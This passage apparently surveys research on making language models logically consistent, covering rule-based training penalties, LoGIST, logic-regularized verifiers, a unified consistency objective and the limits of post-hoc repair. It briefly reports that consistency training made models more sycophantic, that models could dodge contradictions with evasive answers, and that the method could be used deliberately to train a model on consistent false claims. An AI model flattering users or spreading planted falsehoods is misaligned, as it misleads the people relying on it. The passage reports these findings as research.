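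−ln(probability that the rule holds) = −ln 0.37 ≈ 0.99.

Training can reduce the penalty by making the model more confident that Rex is a mammal, or less confident that he is a dog. The rule alone doesn't determine which change is right, so the model also needs some known facts.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of the work, found that a model trained only on labelled facts, without the rules, tended to call everything false, because about 90% of the examples were false. Training with the rules made Macaw more accurate and more consistent, including on animals and plants that it had not seen in training. The advantage was clearest when few conclusions were available to learn from, since with 75% of the data a model could memorise them through ordinary training.

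*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) aims for a different property, that a model gives the same answer to logically equivalent questions. The researchers used their method, LoGIST, to train Llama-3.1-8B on puzzles with "if-then" rules, then tested whether its answers changed when they rewrote the puzzles, for example by adding double negations. The next table gives the average share of changed answers across four kinds of rewriting.

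| Training method | Without LoGIST (%) | With LoGIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| imitating correct answers | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31.0 | 15.3 |
| reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 35.6 | 19.8 |

The improvement extended to forms of logic that weren't in the training puzzles. But the rates that halved in the last two rows were high to begin with, and plain imitation without LoGIST was already about as stable as GRPO with LoGIST.

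*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses consistency to train a separate verifier, which classifies a model's attempts at a problem as correct or incorrect from the model's internal activations. The verifier must give opposite verdicts on "this answer is correct" and "this answer is incorrect", and the same verdict on all attempts that reach the same answer. Training on these rules requires no answer key. A verifier could satisfy the first rule by assigning everything a probability of 0.5, so training must also reward definite verdicts.

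Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such methods are versions of one objective. Let φ be 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it is not. Training then maximises

ordinary training score + λ × (average value of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. (Alternatives are to allow only models that satisfy the requirement exactly, or to move the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers.) Their main argument is practical: a model can often recognise that two answers conflict even when it would not have produced compatible answers itself.

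The ordinary score has to stay in the formula because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by giving evasive answers. The pressure for consistency can still reinforce the wrong behaviour, since a model that flatters everyone in the same way is consistent. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. They also leave open when such training would make a model too rigid for tasks where context should change the answer.

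### What repair cannot fix

All these methods enforce only the rules that somebody has listed or a model has generated. One question-answering model told Kassner and colleagues that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. BeliefBank's rules would not have caught this contradiction, because they are about animals and plants. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusts a system's forecasts after they are made, which makes them more consistent without making them less accurate, but people still have to specify how the events are related. The method handles only three types of relation, and is too slow and expensive for large groups of forecasts.

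A repair can also keep a false answer and drop true ones. Suppose the model had given "dog" a confidence of 0.4, "mammal" 0.3 and "fish" 0.95. The repair that gives up the least total confidence would then keep "fish" and drop the other two, giving up 0.7. If Rex is a dog, this repair increases the number of false answers from one to three. The rules and weights would not reveal the mistake, because the new answers are consistent. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use their method to train a model on a consistent set of false claims.

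Finally, a system can be consistent even if the language model inside it is not. After REFLEX has rejected the claim that spiders give live birth, the model would still accept it if someone asked directly. This may not matter to people who see only the repaired answers, but every new question draws on the unrepaired model again. According to *VAL-Bench* (2025), one reason researchers can't simply carry out the same revision inside the network is that they have no operation that detects contradiction or consequence among its internal representations.

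Training does change the model, but more consistent answers still don't show that anything stable lies behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tested this with a guessing game in which a model had to keep a number in mind while answering questions about it. The researchers repeatedly asked the model for the number and compared each reply with the first. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the number less stable while reducing contradictions among the model's answers to the other player, so a solver that checked only those answers would have found less to repair.
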